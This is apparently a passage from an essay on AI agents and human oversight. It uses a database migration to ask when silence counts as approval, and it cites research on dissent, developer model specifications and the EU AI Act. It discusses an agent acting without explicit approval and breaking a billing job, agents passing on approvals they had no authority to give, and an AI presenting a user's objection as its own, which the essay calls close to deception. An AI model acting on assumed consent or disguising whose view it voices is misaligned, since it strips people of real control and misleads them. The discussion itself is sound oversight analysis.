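If nobody objects, a team can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan, but people can dismiss a critic who is only playing a part. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a devil's advocate could replace a person who really disagrees. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, 2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had one of three kinds of assigned devil's advocate. The groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than any of the others. In a related experiment about a personal injury case, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

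Other experiments suggest that an assigned critic is better than no critic but less effective than a colleague who really disagrees. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) had 201 employees and managers make a decision in groups of three, and measured whether they looked mainly for information that supported their favorite option. Real disagreement within the group reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than following one expert's unchallenged recommendation.

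In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested a language model that argued against the emerging consensus in group decisions. Each of the 12 groups had three senior members and one junior, and made decisions with and without the AI. Participants were more satisfied with the process and the outcome when the AI took part, and the improvement was particularly clear for members in the minority. Mental workload rose slightly, but the increase was not significant.

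The experiment suggests that people find such a discussion satisfying. It is weaker evidence that the AI brings out facts people are hiding, because satisfaction doesn't show that people disclosed more, and the seniors had no power over anyone's career after the session ended. The database agent, for example, could argue at length against its own plan without mentioning a billing job it had no information about.

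A companion paper, *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), describes a system aimed at that problem. A member sends an objection privately, and the AI rephrases it and presents it to the group as devil's advocacy, so nobody can tell whose it was. The anonymity protects the member, but Nemeth's results suggest this approach could also weaken the objection, because the group may mistake a colleague's sincere worry for an exercise by the AI. Presenting the objection this way also comes close to deception if people ask whether anyone actually holds the view.

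The agent can avoid this problem when the concern is factual. Once the engineer has privately mentioned the billing job, the agent can confirm it in the old server's logs and cite them to the team. The logs carry more weight than an anonymous complaint. If no log can confirm a doubt, the agent should ask the engineer what it may repeat and in what words.

### Protecting someone who chose to stay quiet

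A private question can expose the person it is meant to help. If only one engineer looks after billing in a country, an anonymous note about that country's billing job identifies its author. An employer may also be able to read private exchanges with the agent, so the agent shouldn't promise confidentiality it can't guarantee.

A simple precaution is for the agent to put the same question to every system owner before every migration, so that being asked reveals nothing. People should also be able to decline to answer, and the agent shouldn't keep pressing, since someone who chose silence may know the risks better than the agent does.

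A delay can also expose an objector if the manager knows that the agent postpones a migration only after an objection. The agent could hide the reason by postponing some plans at random for extra checks. Suppose 3% of plans draw a private objection and the agent also postpones 7% of the rest. When a manager sees a delay, the chance that somebody objected is then only about 31%. The team would have to know about the policy in advance, and about seven in every hundred plans would be delayed at random. Survey researchers use the same idea to ask about embarrassing behavior. In the randomized response method, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, chance partly determines each answer, so no single answer proves anything about the person who gave it.

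All this takes time. Asking each of the four or five people whose systems use the database one question seems reasonable before switching to the new server, but excessive before copying the data. A named person may also not reply, which leaves the agent with silence again, so it needs one of the first two rules as a fallback.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behavior the company wants from its models, combines the first two rules. It notes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, and says Claude should look for ways to reduce this, such as asking a question while continuing with other work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It says a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. The constitution sets no waiting time and gives no general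 rule for interpreting a missing reply.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage under which GPT may help users reflect, but may not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. So even an agent that could predict with 95% accuracy that the manager would approve the switch would not have approval if the manager hadn't answered.

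The new edition allows some implied permission. According to KIberblick, when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if a payee's bank details have changed. A standing permission covers the routine case and lapses when something important about it changes. On this reasoning, a team that has not objected to the agent running migrations has not agreed to one that cuts off a billing job.

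OpenAI's Model Spec has a separate rule for side effects. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the old and new texts, GPT needs "explicit and specific" permission for side effects that burden the user well beyond what the request naturally implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms accept. Lost payments would surely qualify, and "looks good" is not specific permission. OpenAI also changed the rule's level so that users can now override it, which nobody could before. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he reports that an AI model thought it made no practical difference. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so a company can't assume that its agent will behave this way.

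Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and models must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If a company required a named owner to approve a migration and the owner never replied, an agent following the draft would have to let the migration fail. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

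### Whose answer counts in a team

A team needs to establish who can approve the migration, who can stop it, and who might know something relevant, because the message "unless someone objects" doesn't distinguish between them. The manager may be the only person who can approve the migration, but the engineer might know something relevant and arguably can stop it.

Anthropic's constitution allows one user to have authority over a project's design and another over its resources, much as in a human organization. Claude should generally follow what the operator, the business that deploys it, says about who can decide what. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions and developers' instructions above users', but it doesn't rank one user above another. In the October 2025 edition, a later instruction replaced an earlier one at the same level. If the manager and the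 engineer both count as users, the engineer's "stop" at 4:55 would cancel the manager's noon approval, and the manager's "ignore that" at 4:58 would cancel the engineer's objection. The last instruction typed would stand unless the company had assigned roles in the developer's instructions.

A sensible set of roles would let more people pause the migration than approve it. The database's owner approves it, the owner of any connected system can pause it, and anyone can report a problem. Many more people can safely have the power to pause because an unnecessary pause does less damage than a mistaken approval. If the manager wants to override a pause, the agent should explain that payments made after the switch will go missing and ask whether to proceed anyway, so that a yes covers the actual risk.

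Approvals also become less reliable as they pass between agents. When an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Anthropic asks Claude to treat it as a report that someone approved. If the planning agent tells a migration agent that "the team approved", the migration agent should find out who approved what. A related problem is that an agent receives another agent's instructions as if they came from a user, so everything looks authorized. Anthropic's automated check examines the task at the handover, when it is still clear that the first agent chose it.

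### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 is the part of the EU AI Act that deals with human oversight, and it covers only high-risk systems. Providers must design these so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
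- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The article doesn't specify whether silence counts as approval. A system that acts unless someone intervenes could comply if the overseer is actually able to notice a problem and stop it. An objection window that runs while everyone is asleep would be hard to defend. Silence is not enough for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, because nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person requirement can be waived in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

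Article 26 also requires organizations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior engineer who understands the billing job but isn't sure they're allowed to stop the migration would lack the authority.

The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026 to the uses on its high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring. In 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary company's database migration is not on the list. A migration could come under the Act if the agent served as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, and the company would then have to show that the people in the channel could have stopped the agent.
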